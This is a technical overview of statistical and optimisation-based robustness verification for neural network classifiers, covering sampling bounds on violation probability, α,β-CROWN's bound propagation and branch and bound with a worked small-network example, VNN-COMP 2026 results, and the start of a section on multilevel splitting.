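# Statistical and optimisation-based verification of neural network robustness

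## Two questions about small changes to an input

Robustness verification aims to show that small changes to an input do not change a neural network's answer. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which take a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) traces the problem to experiments that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2014, in which barely visible changes to an image switched the label a deep network gave it.

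Two families of methods assess how small changes to an input affect a network's answer. Optimisation-based verifiers try to prove that even the worst permitted change does not alter the answer. Statistical methods run the network on randomly drawn changes and use the results to estimate how often the answer alters. These methods address different questions, and a good answer to one can be nearly useless as an answer to the other.

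### Margins, regions and violations

A classifier computes a score zₖ(x) for each class k and returns the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an input that the classifier labels correctly, and let t be its true class. The margin at any input x is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other:

m(x) = zₜ(x) − max { zₖ(x) : k ≠ t }

The network chooses the true class when the margin is positive and another class when it is negative. A margin of zero is a tie. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) count ties as failures in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, and the definitions below do the same.

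The perturbation region B is the set of changed inputs under consideration. It is usually an ℓ∞ ball, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, or an ℓ2 ball, which limits the straight-line distance from x₀. A violation, also called a counterexample or adversarial example, is an input in B with m(x) ≤ 0.

The last of these names has several meanings. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, distinguish three: the classifier gives the perturbed input a label that differs from (1) the label it gives x₀, (2) the true label of x₀, or (3) the perturbed input's own true label. The first two are equivalent when the classifier labels x₀ correctly. The third would require labelling every perturbed input by hand, so in practice everyone assumes that B is small enough for the true class to be the same throughout.

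With these definitions the two questions are short. The worst-case question is whether

min { m(x) : x in B } > 0.

This is an optimisation problem, NP-hard to solve exactly for common networks, and a proof that the answer is yes is a deterministic certificate. The frequency question first fixes a probability distribution D over B and then asks for

p = P( m(X) ≤ 0 ), with X drawn from D.

This is the violation probability, which Webb and colleagues proposed as a measure of robustness in its own right. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets p as the share of violations in an infinite sequence of independent draws. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the same margin and integral as Webb and colleagues.

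Unlike the worst-case question, the frequency question cannot be answered until somebody chooses a distribution. Bai, Tempo and Fu faced the same choice in control engineering. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, they used two worst-case criteria to argue for the uniform distribution, which is also the usual default for neural networks. The distribution D may also vary with x₀, as the definition in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) allows. For example, a camera's noise may be stronger in bright areas.

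### Probability zero is not quite absence

A network can have a violation probability of exactly zero and still not be verified in the classical sense, if its violations occupy no volume. Webb and colleagues equate the two, which is almost right. For example, suppose a two-class network gives the true class the score |x₁ − a| and the other class the score 0, where a is some value that the first coordinate can take inside B. The margin is zero on the slice x₁ = a, so its minimum is not positive and the worst-case answer is no. But the slice has no volume, so a uniform draw lands on it with probability zero, and the violation probability is zero.

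With uniform noise and a continuous network, this can happen only through ties. If the margin is strictly negative at one point of the ball, continuity makes it negative in a small neighbourhood too, and uniform noise lands in that neighbourhood with positive probability. A distribution that leaves out part of B, however, can miss violations of any volume.

The technicality does not arise for digital images, but a larger problem does. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values can change by up to 8 brightness steps in either direction, which gives 17 possible levels per value. The region then contains 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. If exactly one is a violation, its probability under uniform noise is about 10⁻³⁷⁸⁰, which is positive but too small for any experiment to distinguish from zero.

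### What a clean run of draws establishes

Suppose that a tester draws n inputs independently from D and sees no violation. Each draw misses the violations with probability 1 − p, so all n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were θ or more, a clean run would have probability at most (1 − θ)ⁿ. The tester can push this below any chosen δ by taking enough draws:

(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ δ, which holds once n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − θ).

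(Both logarithms are negative, so the division reverses the inequality.) A tester who fixes such an n in advance and certifies "p is below θ" only after a clean run issues a false certificate with probability at most δ, so the confidence is 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.01, the formula gives 4,603 draws for θ = 0.001 and about 4.6 million for θ = one in a million. When θ is small, n is close to ln(1/δ)/θ, so making θ a thousand times smaller requires about a thousand times as many draws, whereas cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the number. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. This gives the "rule of three" in medical statistics, which says that if none of n patients has a side effect, its rate is below 3/n at that confidence.

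The formula includes neither the input dimension nor the size of the network, because each draw contributes only a yes or no. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) makes the same point about a related bound, whose sample count does not depend on the number or width of the layers. Each draw requires a run of the network, so draws take longer with a larger network.

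The result predates its use on neural networks. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived explicit sample bounds for control systems with uncertain parameters and stressed how much smaller they were than the classical ones. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, requires about 2.65 million draws to estimate p to within 0.001 at 99% confidence. A clean run needs only 4,603 because it supports a much weaker claim, an upper limit on a probability that is already small. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) states that the bound is necessary as well as sufficient, so a better analysis of clean runs cannot lower the figure. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses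 the same expression to choose how many inputs to sample when estimating the range of values inside a network, and *SMC-ES* (2026) relies on a guarantee of the same form to check control policies.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

θ and δ are both small probabilities, but they describe different things. The violation probability belongs to the network, the region and the distribution, and it has the same value whether or not anyone samples. Confidence belongs to the sampling procedure. A certificate with θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 is a claim that more than 99.9% of random changes are harmless, obtained by a method that would wrongly pass a worse network at most one time in a hundred. More draws can raise the confidence as high as anyone likes without making the network any safer.

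The distinction matters when there are many certificates. Someone who tests 10,000 images separately at δ = 0.01 should allow for up to 100 false certificates on average. For all 10,000 to hold together with 99% confidence, it is enough to set δ to one in a million for each image, which takes 13,809 draws per image. A developer who tests, finds a violation, retrains and tests again has a similar problem, since every round is another chance to pass by luck. In *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) handle this case by drawing fresh samples and reducing the allowed error probability in each round. One of their schedules allows 6δ/(π²k²) in round k, which keeps the total at or below δ however many rounds there are.

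### When some draws are violations

A single violation among the draws settles the worst-case question. The answer is no, the offending input proves it, and no confidence level is involved. The frequency question remains open, and the standard tool for it is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If k of the n draws are violations, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have probability exactly δ:

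∑ᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, the formula for a run with no failures. The lower limit uses the same method with "k or more" in place of "k or fewer", and a two-sided interval uses δ/2 for each limit.

Three violations in 4,603 draws give an observed rate of 0.00065. The upper limit at 99% confidence is about 0.0022, so the tester can no longer certify θ = 0.001. The two-sided 99% interval runs from about 0.00007 to 0.0024, so its upper end is more than thirty times its lower end. The interval is wide partly because its coverage never drops below the stated confidence, whatever the true p. The textbook alternative, which approximates the binomial distribution by a normal one, fails at k = 0, the most important case for verification, because its interval then has zero width however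 few draws were made.

A tester who expects a few violations can plan for them. Alamo and colleagues show that

n ≥ (1/θ) ( k + ln(1/δ) + √(2k ln(1/δ)) )

draws are enough to certify θ while tolerating up to k violations. For k = 3 and the values above this comes to 12,862, somewhat more than the 10,000 or so that an exact calculation requires.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

An image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of d = 3,072 numbers. Suppose a two-class classifier has a linear margin, m(x) = w·x + b, in which every weight is 1, and let B be the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀. Within B, lowering every coordinate by ε reduces the margin the most. The reduction is ε‖w‖₁ = 3,072ε, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Suppose the margin at x₀ is half of that, 1,536ε.

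For the worst-case question, the minimum margin over B is 1,536ε − 3,072ε = −1,536ε, and the input with every coordinate lowered by ε is a violation. Lowering every coordinate by ε/2 is enough to reach a tie. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* that, in general, the ℓ∞ distance from a point to the boundary of a linear classifier is the size of the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, which is ε/2 here.

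Now let the noise be uniform, so that each coordinate moves independently by an amount between −ε and ε. A violation requires the 3,072 moves to add up to −1,536ε or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sum of d independent quantities, each with a range of length L, falls t or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−2t²/(dL²)). With L = 2ε and t = dε/2 this is

exp(−2(dε/2)² / (4dε²)) = exp(−d/8) = exp(−384), or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷.

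If a machine had tested a billion random changes per second since the beginning of the universe, the expected number of violations would be less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The true probability of a violation is smaller than Hoeffding's inequality suggests, because the inequality uses only the range of each move. The standard deviation of the sum is ε√(3,072/3) = 32ε, so the nearest violation is 48 standard deviations from the mean. A bound that uses this variance gives a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

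So the tester with 4,603 clean draws correctly certifies p < 0.001, and the true p is far smaller. The region still contains a violation that is easy to construct from the weights. Random changes mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √d, but an adversary can choose the sign of every change to push the output towards a violation, which makes the sum grow like d. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that linear models are vulnerable because, with enough inputs, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

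The weights matter as much as the dimension. Suppose the classifier still has 3,072 inputs but uses only the first, with weight 1 and a margin of ε/2, again half the largest drop. The worst-case answer and the distance to the boundary are the same as before, but uniform noise now produces a violation one time in four, whenever the first coordinate falls by ε/2 or more. Franceschi and colleagues show that, in general, the radius at which random ℓ∞ noise starts to cause errors is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the worst-case distance, where ‖w‖₂ is the straight-line length of the weight vector. This ratio is √d, about 55, for equal weights and 1 for a single active weight. For weights in a random direction it is about 0.8√d, so the equal-weights case is closer to typical than it looks.

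Franceschi and colleagues found much the same gap in a deep network, which is not linear. On VGG-19, an image classifier, they measured the noise radius at which 1.5% of random changes caused an error, for 200 photographs and several kinds of uniform noise. Their formula predicted this radius accurately, although they had to estimate the worst-case distance with an attack algorithm because no formula gives it for a deep network. Their argument requires the boundary between classes to be roughly flat near x₀, but does not require the network's output to be linear there. The output does not appear to be linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image towards an adversarial example crosses many linear pieces, and significantly more than a path in a random direction.

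Which question to ask therefore depends on where the changes come from. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions and that worst-case robustness is too strict a requirement for practical networks. This argument is reasonable for noise from a sensor, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who can read the network's weights. Wang and colleagues give a medical example in which the worst-case measure is misleading. In their example, no small change can fool one network on 80% of scans, but scanner noise often fools it on the other 20%. That network may misdiagnose more patients than one that withstands 95% of random changes overall but has a worst-case guarantee on fewer scans.

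An attacker with limited freedom falls between these cases, though closer to the worst one than might be expected. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses an attacker who can make any change within a random r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. It finds that, against a linear classifier, the attacker needs a change about √(d/r) times as long as the shortest possible one, in ℓ2 distance. With d = 3,072 and r = 768, the change is only about twice as long.

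## Proving robustness by optimisation: α,β-CROWN

For a linear classifier, the lowest margin in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is the margin at x₀ minus ε‖w‖₁. A network with hidden layers has no such simple formula, so a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin and checks whether the bound is positive. α,β-CROWN is a verifier of this kind that won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, in 2025 and 2026. It first computes a quick linear bound on the output. If that bound is too loose to show whether the margin stays positive, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one.

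Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs h = max(0, s). The unit is active when s is positive and inactive when s is negative. When the set of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input and the minimum is easy to find. But N units allow up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive units, and the inputs in a perturbation region can produce a great many of them.

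Verifiers usually compare the true class with one other class at a time. They add a final layer that subtracts the other class's score from the true class's score, and they certify the region once every such difference has a positive lower bound.

### Why exact verification is NP-hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

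The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that does this with 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. All known algorithms for 3-SAT take exponential time in the worst case.

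Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, and one ReLU can represent a clause. For the example above, max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 when the clause fails (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Two more ReLUs per variable can rule out fractional inputs, since max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input at which all these quantities are zero is a solution to the puzzle. A complete verifier that can determine whether such an input exists can therefore solve 3-SAT, so it cannot be fast on every network unless 3-SAT has a fast algorithm.

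NP-hardness describes the worst case, so particular instances may be easy. The benchmark contains 100 of these puzzles, each with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all of them.

### The mixed-integer program and its relaxation

A mixed-integer program can state the worst-case question exactly. Suppose that a unit's sum s is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The program gives the unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

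h ≥ 0,  h ≥ s,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = s, so the unit is active. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. These conditions, together with the linear equations for the sums and the limits on the inputs, describe the network exactly, and a solver can minimise the margin subject to them.

A unit is called stable if its sum cannot change sign within the region. It needs no such variable, because its output is always s or always 0. The solver's work grows mainly with the number of unstable units, so narrow ranges [l, u] help a great deal. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes the ranges by its own methods and then uses this exact formulation.

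If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the program becomes linear and much easier to solve. Eliminating a then leaves three conditions:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ s,  h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against s, the relaxed constraints enclose a triangle whose upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The true values of s and h always lie inside this triangle, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true minimum. A positive relaxed minimum therefore certifies robustness. A negative one may simply come from a point in the triangle that the network cannot produce.

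Linear programs are still slow to solve for large networks, especially when a verifier has to solve thousands of them. CROWN, published in 2018, avoids them by bounding each unit with only one upper and one lower line and substituting these lines backwards through the network.

### Interval bounds on a small network

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* works through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs and one output f, which plays the part of the margin:

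s₁ = 2x₁ + x₂  and  s₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

s₃ = 4h₁ − 2h₂  and  s₄ = 2h₁ + h₂

f = −2h₃ + h₄

The original input is (0, 1), where f = 6. With ε = 2, x₁ lies between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3.

The simplest method computes the ranges for each layer from the ranges for the layer before it. The sum s₁ lies in [−5, 7] and s₂ in [−10, 18], so h₁ lies in [0, 7] and h₂ in [0, 18]. In the next layer, s₃ lies in [−36, 28] and s₄ in [0, 32], so the output range is [−56, 32].

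This calculation takes little more time than running the network twice, but it treats every quantity as if it could vary independently. The lower end, −56, would require h₃ = 28 and h₄ = 0 at once. But h₃ reaches 28 only when h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 0, which makes h₄ = 14.

The true minimum is −33, at the input (2, 1.5), so the region contains violations. At that input, s₁ = 5.5, s₂ = 0, s₃ = 22 and s₄ = 11, which gives f = −44 + 11. The true maximum is 132/7, or about 18.86, at (6/7, 3); the paper gives 18.89. The example is useful for comparing how close each method gets to −33.

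### Backward propagation in CROWN

CROWN starts from the output and works back to the inputs. The interval bounds above show that s₄ is never negative, so h₄ = s₄. The unit with sum s₃ is unstable, so CROWN has to replace h₃ with a line. Since h₃ has the negative coefficient −2, a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on h₃, which is the top edge of the triangle:

h₃ ≤ 28(s₃ + 36)/64 = 0.4375s₃ + 15.75

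This gives

f ≥ −0.875s₃ + s₄ − 31.5.

Now s₃ and s₄ can be written in terms of the first layer's outputs:

f ≥ −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5

The coefficient of h₁ is negative, so CROWN again uses the top edge, h₁ ≤ 7(s₁ + 5)/12. The coefficient of h₂ is positive, so it needs a lower bound on h₂. Any line h₂ ≥ αs₂ with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the example takes α = 0. The result is

f ≥ −0.875s₁ − 35.875 = −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

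This is a linear function of the inputs, so the formula for linear classifiers applies. Its minimum is −42, at (2, 3). Swapping the upper and lower lines in the same procedure gives an upper bound of about 24.3. CROWN has therefore narrowed the bounds on the output from [−56, 32] to [−42, 24.3]. The true range is [−33, 18.86].

The improvement comes from the substitution step. When CROWN writes s₃ and s₄ in terms of h₁ and h₂, the effects of h₁ through the two units partly cancel. Intervals cannot represent this cancellation.

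Several other verifiers use zonotopes, which also preserve such dependencies. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre point and adding a list of directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. CORA, used in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, passes a zonotope forwards through the layers. It transforms the set exactly at each linear layer. At each nonlinear layer, it uses a linear approximation and adds an interval that covers the error. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that limiting the number of directions makes the calculation faster but less precise.

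### Optimised slopes: the α in the name

The choice α = 0 in the example was arbitrary. Every value from 0 to 1 gives a true lower bound on f, but some bounds are much tighter than others. With α = 1 the bound would be −66, which is worse than plain intervals. Choosing α = 7/88, about 0.08, raises the bound from −42 to −40.69 and makes the coefficient of x₂ in the final line zero.

α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the method used to train networks but applied here to the bound. The search can stop at any time without making the result unsound, since every slope it tries is valid. A poor search only gives a weaker bound.

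The same method can tighten the ranges of the hidden units. In the example, a backward pass from s₃ with its own slope of 7/24 lowers the upper limit of s₃ from 28 to 24.5. This shrinks the triangle for h₃, and optimising the slope for h₂ again then gives a lower bound of −36.75 on f. Tightening the ranges takes more computation because each unstable unit needs its own backward pass, but a graphics processor (GPU) can run many passes at once.

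Memory then becomes a limit, because standard implementations keep the network's weights and all the relaxation coefficients on a single GPU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapt two techniques for training large models so that α,β-CROWN can divide the weights and coefficients among several GPUs.

### Branch and bound, and the β in the name

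Suppose the last layer of the small network also added 34 to its output. The true minimum would be 1, so the network would be robust on this region. But CROWN's lower bound would be −8, and optimised slopes would only raise it to −2.75. Both bounds are negative, so neither proves robustness, and the verifier has to split the problem.

The verifier picks an unstable unit and considers two cases, one where the unit's sum is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. In each case the unit is linear and needs no triangle. If a case is still undecided, the verifier splits another unit. On the small network, four cases are enough. The table gives f without the added 34.

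| Case | f within the case | Lowest value over the whole box | Bound using the case's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ ≤ 0 | h₂ | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≤ 0 | −12x₁ − 6x₂ | −42 | −33 |
| s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 0, s₃ ≤ 0 | x₁ + 6x₂ | −8 | 0 |
| s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 0, s₃ ≥ 0 | −27x₁ + 14x₂ | −68 | −33 |

The third column shows why splitting alone is not enough. In the second case f is exactly linear, yet its lowest value over the box is still −42. That value occurs at (2, 3), where s₂ = 6, which violates the case's condition s₂ ≤ 0. The bound has to take this condition into account.

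β-CROWN does this with a multiplier. When s₂ ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0, the product βs₂ is zero or negative, so f + βs₂ is never above f. Any lower bound on f + βs₂ over the whole box is therefore also a lower bound on f within the case. With β = 1.5,

−12x₁ − 6x₂ + 1.5(−3x₁ + 4x₂) = −16.5x₁,

whose minimum over the box is −33. In the fourth case the condition is s₂ ≥ 0, so the verifier subtracts βs₂ instead, and β = 3.5 again leaves −16.5x₁. With 34 added back, every case has a lower bound of at least 1, which proves that the modified network is robust.

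The multipliers are Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to handle constraints in optimisation. As with the slopes, every permitted value gives a sound bound, and gradient ascent searches for the best one. Earlier verifiers passed the split conditions to a linear programming solver. According to *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, the newer methods solve an equivalent problem by bound propagation and are much faster because they run on GPUs.

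Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. It must end, because once every unit has been split, the network is linear in each case and the bound can be made exact. But the number of cases can double with every split, so the choice of unit to split matters a lot. A verifier succeeds in practice when it can discard most cases after splitting only a small share of the units.

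Some verifiers split the perturbation region itself, which works well when there are few inputs. The long-standing ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 hidden units but only five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify them, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

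α,β-CROWN also includes more recent refinements. It adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of active and inactive units, and it can split nonlinear functions other than ReLU. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that the verifier has already ruled out. On one set of control problems it reduced total running time by more than half.

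### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the tools used a machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which are supposed to total at most six hours.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network on them. Tools get no bonus for speed. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, however many instances the benchmark contains.

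α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the main ("regular") track. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second was vibecheck, with 2,279 points and 3,108 instances. PyRAT, in third place, had 1,814 points.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". It decided only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which builds on eight years of published research. Vibecheck came first on several benchmarks, often in a tie.

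Almost a third of the instances behind the 94% figure, 1,080 of them, come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN decided all of these and 91% of the rest. However, several benchmarks were designed to exclude easy instances, so the 94% may understate how α,β-CROWN would do on a random sample of test images.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input to lower the margin while keeping it inside the region. If this fails, it tries CROWN and α-CROWN, then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a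 GPU and images that CROWN can verify by itself had already been excluded from some benchmarks. Still, finding violations where they exist seems to be easier than proving that there are none, which requires the more elaborate methods.

### How large a network can be

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether α,β-CROWN will succeed, as Ladner and colleagues' results show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
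|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The VGG16 result is the most impressive in the table, but it covers only 18 instances of one network. The perturbations range from a single pixel to the whole image, and the benchmark's description gives no radii, so the result does not establish robustness at any particular ε. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, against an average limit of 1,200. Such a jump is typical of branch and bound, where a property that can be settled with the first bounds takes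 seconds and a slightly harder one can take a hundred times as long.

The lattice networks are almost as large, but they have only two inputs and many zero weights. α,β-CROWN decided even the large ones within seconds.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet more than a third of their instances remained undecided. The benchmark's designers had already simplified them. The networks have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classify small CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy. The radius is also tiny, at ε = 1/255, or one brightness step. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, mostly in about a second, but the designers had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample, so the benchmark could hardly expose a false proof.

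### What makes an instance hard

*Architecture.* Transformers are difficult because of self-attention, the operation by which they combine information from different parts of the input. A ReLU network multiplies its internal values only by fixed weights, but self-attention multiplies two varying values by each other. If x lies in [l, u] and y in [l′, u′], one valid lower bound on their product is

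xy ≥ l·y + l′·x − l·l′,

because the difference between the two sides is (x − l)(y − l′), which is never negative. This difference can be as large as (u − l)(u′ − l′), the product of the two widths, and a single attention head contains many such products. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for these products, an approach similar in spirit to the optimised slopes of α-CROWN.

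Networks that round their internal values to −1 or +1 are hard to verify for a different reason, because a small change in a sum can make the output jump. No tool in the 2026 competition proved any property of the three traffic-sign classifiers of this type. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances and left nine undecided.

*Unstable units.* Two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a unit whose sum s is always positive can be replaced by

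max(0, s − c) − max(0, c − s) + c,

which equals s for every value of s. If c lies inside the range of s, the replacement has two unstable units where the original had none. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes networks harder to verify in this general way, by turning stable units into unstable ones without changing the output. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck decided all 120 instances in the ReluSplitter benchmark, whereas PyRAT decided 94 and SuperSimple 52.

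Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Interval-bound training penalises the network when its interval bounds are too loose to prove the correct answer, so the network learns weights for which simple bounds work well. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a related theoretical result: even if interval bounds fail on a network, there is another network with similar outputs on which they succeed. But constructing that network is likely to take exponential time, so the result is of little practical help.

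Even networks trained for verification can be slow to verify completely. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers with a current method for such training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5%) timed out, using more than 800 hours of computing in total without producing an answer.

For CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at ε = 2/255, the timeout rate was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. At ε = 8/255, it was 1.3% for both. The rate was lower at the larger radius partly because the networks trained for it misclassify many more images, and a misclassified image needs no proof. But even among correctly classified images, the standard network's timeout rate was 7.9% at the smaller radius and 2.3% at the larger one, probably because training for a larger radius makes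 more of the network's units stable.

*Radius.* For a fixed network, verification gets harder and then easier as the radius ε grows. The small network from the worked example, without the added 34, shows this around the same input (0, 1). Interval bounds alone prove that f stays positive for ε up to about 0.215. CROWN, with interval ranges for the hidden units, extends this to about 0.26. The true limit is 14/41, about 0.341. Below 0.215 the proof is trivial, and well above 0.341 a search quickly finds a violation. The hard cases lie in between, where the network is robust but the first bounds are too loose to prove it.

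Language models are harder still to verify. The sentence classifiers in the competition are small networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Their input is a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence, and the proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also develop the verifier NeuralSAT, have proposed ZonoGPT (2026) as a step towards verifying large GPT-type models directly.

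## Estimating very rare violations: multilevel splitting

A branch-and-bound verifier gives no answer if it runs out of time, and if it finds a violation, it doesn't show how common violations are. Webb and colleagues addressed both problems by treating verification as the problem of estimating the violation probability p. Their motivating example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly have some violations and is probably too large to verify, but its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to deploy. Webb and colleagues estimated p with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method for simulating rare events that can estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling.

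The method needs a distribution over inputs and a property function s(x) that is non-negative exactly when x violates the property. For a classifier, s(x) = −m(x), where m(x) is the margin. Since the method uses only the network's outputs, it works with any architecture.

### Why plain sampling fails

Plain Monte Carlo sampling estimates the violation probability p as the share of violations among n random inputs. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is small, the relative standard deviation is close to 1/√(np), so a typical relative error of 10% requires n = 100/p draws. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for engineering simulations, where a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ requires 10ʳ⁺² runs.

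If p = 10⁻⁸, that is ten billion runs of the network for a single input. A tester who stopped after ten million runs would see no violation nine times out of ten, and would then estimate p as zero. Failure rates this low can still matter, since a camera recording 30 frames a second takes 100 million frames in about 39 days.

### How splitting works

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of fairly likely ones. Kahn and Harris used the idea in 1951 to estimate how many particles pass through a material. For a network, it requires a series of rising levels of the property function,

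−∞ = L₀ < L₁ < … < Lₖ = 0,

and the identity

p = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) × P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) × … × P(s(X) ≥ 0 | s(X) ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

If the levels are close enough together, every factor is large enough to estimate from a few thousand samples. Nobody knows good levels in advance, so the adaptive version, which Guyader and colleagues described in 2011, chooses them during the run. The user sets the number of samples N, the share ρ to keep at each level and the number of random moves M:

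1. Draw N inputs from the distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level to the value that a share ρ of the samples reach, or to zero if that value is positive. Multiply the running estimate of p (initially 1) by the share of samples at or above the level.
3. If the level is zero, stop and return the estimate.
4. Otherwise discard the samples below the level and draw N new ones from the survivors, with repetition.
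5. Move each sample M times at random without letting it drop below the level, then go back to step 2.

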